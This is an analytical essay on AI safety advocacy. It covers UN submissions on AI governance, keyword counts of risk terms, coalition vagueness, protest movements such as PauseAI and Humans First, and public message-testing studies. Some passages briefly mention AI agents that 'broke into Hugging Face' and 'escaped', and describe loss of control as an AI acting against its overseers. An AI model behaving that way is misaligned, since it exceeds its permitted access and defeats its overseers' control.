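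The same reader quoted CeSIA's summary of its response to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual forum open to all member states. In the summary, CeSIA asks for red lines and gives five examples of what they should prevent: autonomous weapons of mass destruction, biological risks, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and dangers to children. It leaves out loss of control, which Segerie considers more urgent than biological risk. The full response may cover it, but many officials will read only the summary.

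Segerie also cites Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on extinction risk, who complained in October 2025 that an update to the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. Segerie counts this as self-censorship, but the report's many expert contributors hold different views and may instead have disagreed about what to include.

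### What 1,534 submissions can show

CeSIA also collected the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue and searched them for exact strings of text. The last two rows of the table come from later checks that used language models to interpret the submissions.

| Search or check | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
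| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
| A reader's check for loss of control and similar concerns | 108 | 7% |
| Segerie's check for explicitly existential concerns | About 9 | 0.6% |

A keyword search measures which words people use. People in AI safety use "takeover" among themselves, so its near absence mainly shows that few submitters share their vocabulary. "Cyber" is part of "cybersecurity" and "cyberbullying", so some of the 518 matches may have little to do with dangerous AI.

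The reader who found 108 submissions thought the original count was misleading and had Anthropic's model Claude check every response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, had written about systems acting "in ways their developers cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct" in a sentence that contained none of the search terms.

Segerie replied that loss of control is not the same as existential risk. With another model's help, he reviewed 64 submissions that his software had labelled as being about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. That count may be too low because he reviewed fewer submissions than the 108 the reader had counted. If the same proportion of those 108 mentioned such risks, there would be about 15, still only 1% of the total. Both checks also depend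 on how a model classified the text. One of the reader's examples, from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, is about AI reaching a point after which regulation comes too late, which could happen without anyone losing control of a system.

A word count also cannot distinguish support from rejection. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". A search for "existential threat" would have counted her among those worried about one. Similarly, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on digital rights, asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" (CCG and GNI, 2026).

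Segerie treats the low numbers as a sign of self-censorship, which is the weakest part of his argument. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society was the largest group but not the only one. Many of the submitters may never have worried about an AI takeover, in which case leaving it out was not self-censorship. The form also limited answers to 300 words, so even a worried group had to choose what to mention.

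A better test would count how many of the organisations that had already publicly expressed concern about extinction repeated it to the UN. The existing counts do show that an official reading the submissions would have seen the word "cyber" in a third of them and an explicit warning about extinction in hardly any.

### Conflationary alliances

More than 200 of the submissions, or about 13%, called for "red lines", over 13 times as many as used the word "superintelligence". The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a theory about why vague terms attract so much support. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), he introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that holds together because its members use one word for different things.

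Between 2008 and 2018 Critch had about thirty long conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". He remembers 17 different answers, including the ability to examine one's own thoughts, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, and knowing where one's limbs are. Over 80% of the time, people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Yet nearly all of them considered consciousness valuable.

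His argument starts from people who value different things but use the same word for them. They can all agree that whatever the word refers to deserves protection, and the more meanings it covers, the larger their alliance can grow. If someone asks for a definition, any precise answer will suit one faction and disappoint the others, which could break up the alliance. Groups that avoid the question, whether deliberately or out of habit, tend to last longer than groups that answer it.

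The interviews are weak evidence. Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. He also steered people away from general words, such as "awareness" and "experience", that more of them might have agreed on. One reviewer marked the post down for misleading methodology. But the argument about alliances doesn't depend on the interviews and can help explain other cases.

The phrase "unacceptable risks" fits the first part of the argument well. For Segerie, it includes loss of control. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) applies it to human rights and calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. Segerie and Global Partners Digital could both sign a demand for red lines against unacceptable risks. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities when he addressed the Dialogue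 in July.

The part about resisting clarification fits badly, because several supporters of red lines are asking for definitions. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls agreed definitions a critical outcome for the Dialogue. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats red lines as thresholds that evidence from real incidents can help refine. Global Partners Digital wants governments to help define the scope of red lines. Supporters have a practical reason to ask, since governments cannot enforce an undefined prohibition. The factions may still disagree when they start drafting.

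The joint submission fits the theory even less well. According to Segerie, the groups that wrote it already shared a fear of catastrophe, so naming it would not have divided them. They kept the phrase vague so that officials could read their own worries into it. The group lost one member, CeSIA, which refused to sign because of the vagueness.

"AI safety" is closer to what Critch had in mind, and he mentions "safety" as a possible example without arguing for it. The term covers chatbots that harm children as well as systems that might kill everyone, and people can use it for a long time before discovering that they disagree. The contractor mapping the field for MATS seems to have had that experience with the Human Line Project. A belief requirement would force everyone to say what they meant, but it would shrink the alliance. Some groups do try to settle the meaning openly. CCG and GNI, for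 example, made their request about nuclear and biological risks while explaining what the UN should include in "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch says that he tries to build conflationary alliances only when he is willing to acknowledge openly that people mean different things by the shared term. A coalition can also be open by listing what each faction wants. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for red lines on mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Officials learn much more from this list than from the phrase "unacceptable risks", though it does not include loss of control.

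### When a door-opener is worth it

The drafters had some reason to fear that officials would stop reading. After the AI summit in Delhi, the commentator Dean Ball reported that people in global policy circles consider talk of powerful AI impolite and see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. But Segerie points out that Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand.

Segerie also unintentionally gives a reason to use a letter just to get a meeting. He thinks a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff changes almost nothing. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective forms of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If so, a letter has little chance of convincing anyone that AI could cause extinction, and the best it can do is get the group a meeting.

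The value of a vague letter then depends on what the group says at that meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explicit letter leads to a meeting 10% of the time and a vague one 30% of the time. An official who received the explicit letter already knows what the group fears, while one who received the vague letter learns it only if the group brings it up, which happens with probability *r*. The vague letter informs more officials if 0.3*r* is greater than 0.1, so *r* must be above one third. A lobbyist who firmly plans to raise the subject should manage that easily, but a group used to avoiding it may not, because the worry about putting an official off applies to the first meeting too.

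Segerie argues that officials start to take a problem seriously after hearing about it repeatedly from independent sources. When ten organisations sign one vague letter, each gives up a chance to be one of those sources. If no meeting follows, the official never learns why the organisations wanted red lines.

Segerie accepts that a group need not be blunt at a first meeting if it can win something, such as whistleblower protection, that doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. Red lines are a poor fit for this approach, because governments must know which risks are unacceptable before deciding where to draw the lines.

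The drafters could have named a danger that officials already accept. G7 ministers had recently included cyber risks in a declaration, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but left out loss of control. But a letter that mentioned only cyberattacks might have led to rules about cyberattacks alone, as Mikhail Samin warned in his argument for candour, and naming no risk at least avoided that.

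Another commenter, with some experience in Washington, could not name anyone who had won over a political operator by talking about superintelligence and loss of control. The commenter had succeeded with the example of a terrorist cell using AI to make a virus that kills millions. Many people who fear extinction also worry about such an attack, so they can use the example honestly, and a political operator doesn't have to believe in an AI takeover to take it seriously.

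Organisations that won't name the risk themselves can also invite someone who will. AI Safety Connect, which organises side events at international AI summits, had policymakers listen to the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Segerie says some of the policymakers were shaken afterwards. The organisers could still present themselves as merely the hosts.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified after the July session. Red lines are not among them, despite the support they attracted, but protecting children from AI is included under human rights. The omission doesn't show that the vague approach failed, since explicit warnings about extinction did no better and governments had many reasons to avoid firm prohibitions.

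The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Segerie wants safety groups to bring one shared demand to such meetings, and suggests it could be based on red lines. His model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to make the same request. Supporters of red lines have not yet agreed on what to prohibit, whereas those organisations all knew which weapons they wanted to ban.

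## Building a popular movement on everyday concerns about AI

On 21 March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its one demand was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other company does the same. This was much more specific than "red lines". According to the group, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. The marchers wanted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to match him.

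Michaël Trazzi, an organiser who had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office in 2025, gave the danger of human extinction as the reason for the march. Futurism reported that he called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. He may be right, but the march was small. The event page lists 189 attendees, though that is probably the number who registered. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens". Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and described them as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. An AI-generated image of the protest showed a dense crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real signs were more esoteric. One demanded a pause from anyone who was not "consistently candid", an allusion to the OpenAI board's reason for dismissing Altman in 2023.

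The group marched again on 11 July. The writer Robin Sloan, in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), put the crowd in the low hundreds. He supports a pause even if the danger is less than "the doomiest doomers imagine". He went because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it, and he would not have joined a march against AI in general. He is only one marcher, but his reasons conflict with the usual assumption that a campaign must broaden its message to reach people with milder concerns.

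### Marches, council meetings and sign-ups

PauseAI, founded in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier AI development, tried a broader march in London in late February with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Some speakers talked about extinction and others about corporate power, while many marchers had come because of data centres, water or the future of illustrators. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people were there at the peak. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had attracted a few dozen.

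Working with others may account for much of that gain, but interest in AI also grew over those eight months. The San Francisco march, which had a single demand and no partner, drew perhaps 200 people. But San Francisco has many more people who work on AI safety, so comparing the two marches can't show how much breadth adds to turnout.

Protests against data centres are often smaller still, but there are many more of them. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* describes protests of about a dozen people in Atlanta in July and around 50 in the Californian desert. If the 142 protests averaged 30 people each, total attendance would be about 4,300.

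These campaigns also get results. Protesters blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres in their city (Spotlight PA, 2026). Part of the difference in results may come from the target rather than the popularity of the cause, since a town council can refuse a project and its members need local votes, while Sam Altman does not need the marchers' votes.

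Concerns about jobs and children have brought people into AI politics in other ways. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, but they had a union and a contract to negotiate. The child-safety campaigners in the fight over state AI laws worked mainly through letters and petitions.

Neither PauseAI, which has groups in 17 countries, nor Humans First, an American campaign group that launched in March 2026, seems to publish a membership total. According to a newspaper report from early October, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681, nearly 14 times the rate before the summer, in the week when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, according to the same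 report.

Humans First is harder to assess. About 75 people came to its meeting in a Manhattan church in March. Its national day of protest in July included a demonstration of more than 30 people in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but few of them knew much about the group beyond its name.

### The case for a broad movement

Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First until he left this year, starts from an organisers' rule that a movement should put the people most affected at its centre, because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest". The protest in Kenilworth supports his view. Although wildfire smoke had made the air unhealthy and rain was flooding the roads, hardly anyone went home, and one woman came in a wheelchair with an oxygen tank.

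A reader of Transformer objected that the rule makes no sense for extinction, which would affect everybody as badly as possible. The reader is right about the danger, but McCoy's point is about who turns up to protest, and people rarely leave work to protest about something that may happen to everyone in ten years. The harder problem for McCoy is that people who fight a data centre are opposing that particular one, and may stop if the company builds it in the next county.

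McCoy argues that the everyday harms and the extreme ones have the same cause: a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody and are trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies. He calls the concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms". John Sherman of the AI Risk Network likewise wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business", and would seek out anyone with a grievance. The reporter who interviewed him for Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio: the father worries about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

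This link is only partial. A worker who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction both want someone outside the company to be able to refuse it permission, but they may disagree about what that person should refuse. The same reader pointed out that in a loss of control, an AI acts against its overseers. A company could share its profits, protect children and answer to an elected board, and still build a system it could not control. Accountability would help if the public used it to demand caution, but the public could also use it to demand cheaper AI.

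McCoy's third argument is that AI safety will never match the AI industry's money by persuasion, so it needs powerful allies. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that supports the industry, claims to have raised $140 million. The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 is good evidence for the argument, since conservatives, children's groups and musicians did much to defeat it.

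Popular causes also attract spending against them. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million in August and planned to spend millions defending data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) presents the campaign as a response to the backlash. A safety group that joins the fight against data centres gains allies, but it also faces opponents with that much to spend.

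In a comment addressed to Leicht, Sherman wrote that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts, and he wants "regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. His own history complicates the case for starting with everyday concerns, because a blunt warning of extinction recruited him. He was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky predicting that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth.

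### Leicht's argument, link by link

In September 2025, Leicht argued against building a popular movement. Complicated arguments about loss of control will persuade few people to join, so organisers must appeal to feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. Members then commit to a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge the movement by whether it wins that demand. But the policies that would make AI safer keep changing, and nobody can see the risk fall. Members therefore stick to an old demand or turn to an easier, related cause, until people who care mainly about that cause run the movement.

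His examples of outdated demands are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies have long since passed both. What matters for safety has also changed, for instance as companies shift how they divide computing between training models and running them. Experts can drop a demand once it no longer helps, but a mass movement that does so may split because many supporters will feel betrayed.

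Stop the AI Race has so far avoided this problem. A conditional pause was the main demand of its protest outside DeepMind in September 2025 and of both marches in 2026. The demand contains no threshold, so it doesn't need to be revised when models improve. But it has lasted partly because it does not require any company to act first. Hassabis said he was open to the idea, and DeepMind kept working. Sloan quotes a similar statement from the Anthropic Institute, which expects that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. If every company said this and none trusted the others, the marchers would have won their demand, but no company would have slowed down. They would then need to demand verification too, and Leicht's problem would return.

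Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people who disliked the EU for many different reasons behind one policy. He argues that nobody could have transferred that support to another issue, and cites UKIP, the party that had pushed for the referendum, which had weak results in the years afterwards. One of his readers replied that the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, who now tells it that elites thwarted Brexit. On this view, a populist movement can change its demands quite easily as long as it keeps the same enemy. The reader thought this helped Leicht's larger case, because demands that keep growing seldom make good policy.

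The comparison is also weak because the Leave campaign won. If someone thinks a single measure, such as a ban on superintelligence, would remove most of the danger, they would happily accept a movement that achieved it and then fell apart. Leicht's example mainly worries people who, like him, expect AI safety to need a long series of technical adjustments.

His argument that progress is hard to see is stronger. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. There is no similar count for extinction risk from AI, and some apparent victories may do harm. For example, a company that stops releasing its most advanced models may keep using them internally, where fewer outsiders can examine them.

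However, people notice danger more easily than safety, as PauseAI's sign-ups show. People joined in September amid news of escaped agents and a warning about extinction, without PauseAI needing to talk about electricity bills. Leicht could reply that volunteers who join after bad news may leave when the news improves. It is too early to know whether these volunteers will stay.

The need for visible victories pushes a movement more strongly in the direction he fears. An organiser who wants to keep her members' spirits up can stop a data centre this year and show them the empty field, but she can't show them that the probability of extinction has fallen.

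Politicians can also satisfy an everyday concern without reducing the danger from AI. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that the White House disliked, a White House official told her to adopt Trump's energy agenda if she was "serious about lowering costs", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). More power stations might well cut bills, but they would also supply more data centres.

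### Humans First as a test of capture

Humans First is the best available test of whether such a movement gets captured. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, incubated the group and lent it money. Two CAIS staff members registered it in January 2026. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the idea to talks in 2025 with Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's show. Allen fears that technology will replace human beings, but he never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin.

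The recruitment of Amy Kremer is one of the clearest cases of an AI safety group choosing someone for political skill rather than belief. CAIS staff asked people they knew for someone who could lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs an AI safety group, recommended her. Kremer had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009, and the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Steinhauser valued her ability to gather crowds and speak to the media. Kremer said in the summer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months before.

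The first campaign already had little to do with extinction. Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and from their largest investors, Spitfire News reported from the meeting in Manhattan. In April the group rebranded as purely conservative, with Kremer as its chair. Its left wing began to form a separate organisation, and McCoy quit during the split. Allen left too, because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

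In May Kremer and Bannon were among those who signed a letter calling for careful regulation of AI, covered in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). By June the main subject was data centres. In October a bus tour of more than 8,000 miles ended outside the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* describes the group's 13-point charter, which focuses on citizens' rights, local control over construction and a ban on using data centres for unconstitutional surveillance.

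The main campaign moved from political donations to data centres within about three months of the launch, and a newcomer came to lead the group. This fits Leicht's prediction quite well, including the splintering. It is also a fair example of message drift relative to the concerns of CAIS, which funded the group.

His mechanism fits less well, because he expected a mass of members to pull the leaders towards easier causes. Here the leaders changed direction themselves, and criticism from people close to Trump seems to have strongly influenced the conservative rebrand. The protesters in Kenilworth could hardly have redirected Humans First, since most of them barely knew what it was.

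The founding concern also remains. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that when Kremer announced the July protests, she objected to the data centres and to "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". In The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING*, she says the data-centre protests matter so much partly because AI might wipe people out. She also made the case for AI safety to members of Congress in July. A CAIS policy lead, speaking for himself, said before the summer that Humans First and CAIS shared a mission.

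Humans First's demands are a better guide to its aims than the speeches. Its data-centre website calls the group "pro-innovation" and opposes a national moratorium on data centres. It wants transparency, fair deals and the right of communities to protect themselves. Under these demands, a company could give a willing county cheap electricity and a new school, and then train any model it liked. The congressional aide could support all of this. CAIS helped to create the group. If it hoped to slow down the most dangerous work, the group's main demands so far would do that only as a side effect, if enough communities refused data centres at the same time.

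### Whether sponsored support looks artificial

Leicht's warning from the moratorium fight, that support organised by safety funders carries less weight, applies to Humans First too. A senator who hears from 5,000 worried voters cares mainly about the millions who may feel the same, and recruited callers tell her little about them. Worse, the recruiting may make her doubt people who call on their own.

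In the month Humans First launched, Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, accused the group of being a vehicle for effective altruists who wanted to reach the right without revealing themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, shared the article in a post viewed over 21 million times, and Musk called it troubling. An organiser openly described the incubation and the loan in NBC News' report on the dispute, *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, but the criticism continued. By the summer, Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

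The conservative rebrand did not stop the criticism either. In July, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relayed a Fox News review that found a Green Party chapter in Illinois had organised one of the protests and several others were sparsely attended. Townhall, a partisan outlet, treats this as proof of a plot. A simpler explanation is that Humans First invited local groups to sign up, and that people on the left also dislike data centres. In Kenilworth, meanwhile, some progressives hesitated to come because they had heard that the organisers were conservative.

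The people at that protest were genuine. Renee Spaziani and her neighbours were already opposing the local data centre when they joined forces with Humans First, a national group that had not sought them out. Leicht would call their support organic, but critics could still dismiss it because of who had lent Humans First money. This is good evidence for his warning that sponsorship can taint support that would have existed anyway.

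It is unclear how much damage the criticism did. Transformer found it mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. Transformer's main funder has also given CAIS millions of dollars, so Transformer may be inclined to play the problem down, although it reported the connection itself. The criticism did not stop people from protesting, but its effect on legislators, which is what Leicht cares about, is unknown.

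Sherman thought the argument insulted the public. He asked Leicht how he dared to suggest that ordinary parents had no right to rally their neighbours. Leicht answered that he welcomed their engagement and opposed only "building and incubating" it strategically. He added that if people were as worried as Sherman said, nobody needed to build a movement.

That reply is too simple. Worried people may still not know whom to call or when the council meets, and somebody has to book the hall. It might be better to distinguish paying for organisation from choosing the message. A funder who pays for Spaziani's megaphone has not changed her message. CAIS went further, since its staff set up the organisation and looked for people to lead it.

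### Sherman's dismissal and the attack on Altman's home

Leicht also warns that the worst behaviour in a popular movement would discredit the experts. Research on protest finds that a radical group can help moderates if the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could tell AI radicals from experts, because few people know the field well and the two groups may share funders. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives a more hopeful example in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. She also thinks violence can bring down a whole movement.

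In one episode that often comes up in this debate, CAIS hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman regretted the language and explained that he had meant the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once people learned of the danger.

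The second was far more serious. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of AI executives' home addresses in his backpack. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

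Neither episode is evidence against recruiting people with milder concerns. Sherman puts existential risk first, and reports suggest the suspect did too, so both would have met a requirement to believe in it. The episodes also don't show that this belief makes people dangerous. Sherman and the suspect are two people among many thousands, and the suspect was not really a recruit, since anyone could post on that server. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, and neither reportedly had any connection with the suspect.

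The episodes do show a difference in control. CAIS could dismiss Sherman because it employed him, whereas PauseAI could only condemn a man who had used its chat server. Any large movement, whether it campaigns on extinction or on water, will include people its leaders have never met.

Transformer argues instead that a broad movement might have given such anger a peaceful outlet. It points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect if frightening messages reliably radicalised people. The idea of a peaceful outlet is plausible but untested. Many people outside the AI field cheered the attack online, so a broader membership would not necessarily be calmer.

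### Which groups widened in 2026

| Group | First demand | Demand later in 2026 | What happened to its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race | A conditional pause | The same | Up to about 200 marchers in March, low hundreds in July |
| PauseAI | A pause in frontier development | Apparently the same | A joint march of about 300 in London; a surge of volunteers after the summer's incidents |
| Humans First | Politicians refuse money from AI companies | Local control over data centres | Wider geographically, narrower politically |

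PauseAI is the clearest example of a group that has widened its base without giving up its demand. When it marched with Pull the Plug, it kept its own demands and a separate sign-up page, so newcomers knew which group they were joining. Its American branch welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. It would accept a mother who wants a pause for her children's sake, but not someone who fears extinction and prefers light regulation. The congressional aide would probably stay out, because she doesn't think the danger is great enough to justify a pause.

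A rule like this does more to preserve a group's demand than the reasons behind it. The mother might lose interest in a pause once a good child-safety law passes. PauseAI would then lose a member, but she could not have turned it into a child-safety group unless enough people like her had joined to change the rule.

The rule also leaves factual disputes unsettled. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, for example about the water use of data centres. A speaker who thinks the figures on an ally's placard are wrong has to correct the ally or keep quiet, and an agreement on policy doesn't help her choose.

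PauseAI has also joined looser alliances. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) together with ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. The petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, has a goal of a million signatures. It starts with technology billionaires, then covers jobs, surveillance and children, and doesn't mention extinction. PauseAI gave up little by endorsing the declaration, because it could still call for a pause under its own name.

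Pull the Plug may be moving in the opposite direction from Humans First. It began by appealing to people worried about AI's current harms. By October its members included Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had joined after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk. She filmed two other activists unfurling a banner at a London tech industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, so if Pull the Plug's direct action becomes more extreme, the two groups' separate names and sign-up pages will matter more than they did in February.

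## Experiments on which AI concerns move the public

The marches for a pause and the protests against data centres differed in city, target and season as well as message, so their turnout can't show how much the message mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change only the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the test of 1,063 Americans in which messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst.

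### Choosing between eighteen messages

The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative, and the one least likely to. Respondents answered almost 16,000 questions in total, and each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most likely to make them act about as often as they pick it as least likely. Pollsters use this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give all of them high marks.

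| Theme | Overall result | Groups in which it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women; people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
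| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 |

Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk ranked last or second to last of six themes in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Their abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics".

Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic danger that many AI safety groups work on, did better in the test than inequality and mental health, which made up half of the everyday themes. Everyday concerns therefore don't always move the public more than catastrophic ones.

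Three messages are a small sample of what someone might say about extinction. In the mental health theme, a single message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, pulled the average down from about zero. A badly chosen message could have lowered the existential risk theme's score in the same way, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than presentation style.

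The method also ranks messages without measuring how strong each one is. Respondents had to pick the best of four messages even if none would have persuaded them to sign anything, and picking one didn't commit them to doing anything.

Focus groups gave a reason to doubt the top result in particular. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone with that attitude might choose the jobs message in a survey and then sign up for a retraining course instead of writing to her representative.

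The paper is a preprint, released without journal peer review. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. One of the others works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the other for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who work on communication campaigns have a professional interest in finding that the right message would mobilise the public. The four had less reason to want warnings about extinction to fail, because they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

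They explain the poor result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of any of this for AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion about nuclear weapons. They argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

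### Worried when asked, but not otherwise

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried that their child might make friends with an AI and 69% that the child might have a romance with one. But respondents as a whole ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

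Older polls show a similar pattern for extinction. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who agreed with the same sentence a year later. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear weapons. The countries and questions differ, but much of the gap between 70% and 9% probably comes from the prompting, since people can agree with a sentence about AI without having thought about it before.

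Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with the extinction statement. Many thought other threats were more imminent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of these accepted that it might pose other risks. The congressional aide would probably agree with that last group.

It is unclear whether worry about losing control of AI has grown or shrunk. Trippenbach and colleagues say it has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. The forum essay that urges campaigners not to open with extinction also cites Seismic, but reports that worry fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The two figures may come from different survey questions, and until someone reconciles them, neither is good evidence that years of warnings have failed.

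Seismic also looked for the people most likely to act. It gave respondents 15 questions designed to divide opinion, combined answers that tended to go together, and sorted everyone into 20 groups. It then picked five groups with both a readiness for civic action and particular worry about AI or jobs that AI might replace. Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of them.

The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot, protest more than average, and fear for their white-collar jobs. The 31.2 million "World Guardians" are richer and slightly older. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. An AI safety group might find the World Guardians easier to keep as supporters, because no single concession would settle their concerns. This is a guess, since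 results from the later message test are broken down by traits such as age, sex and vote, not by these groups.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

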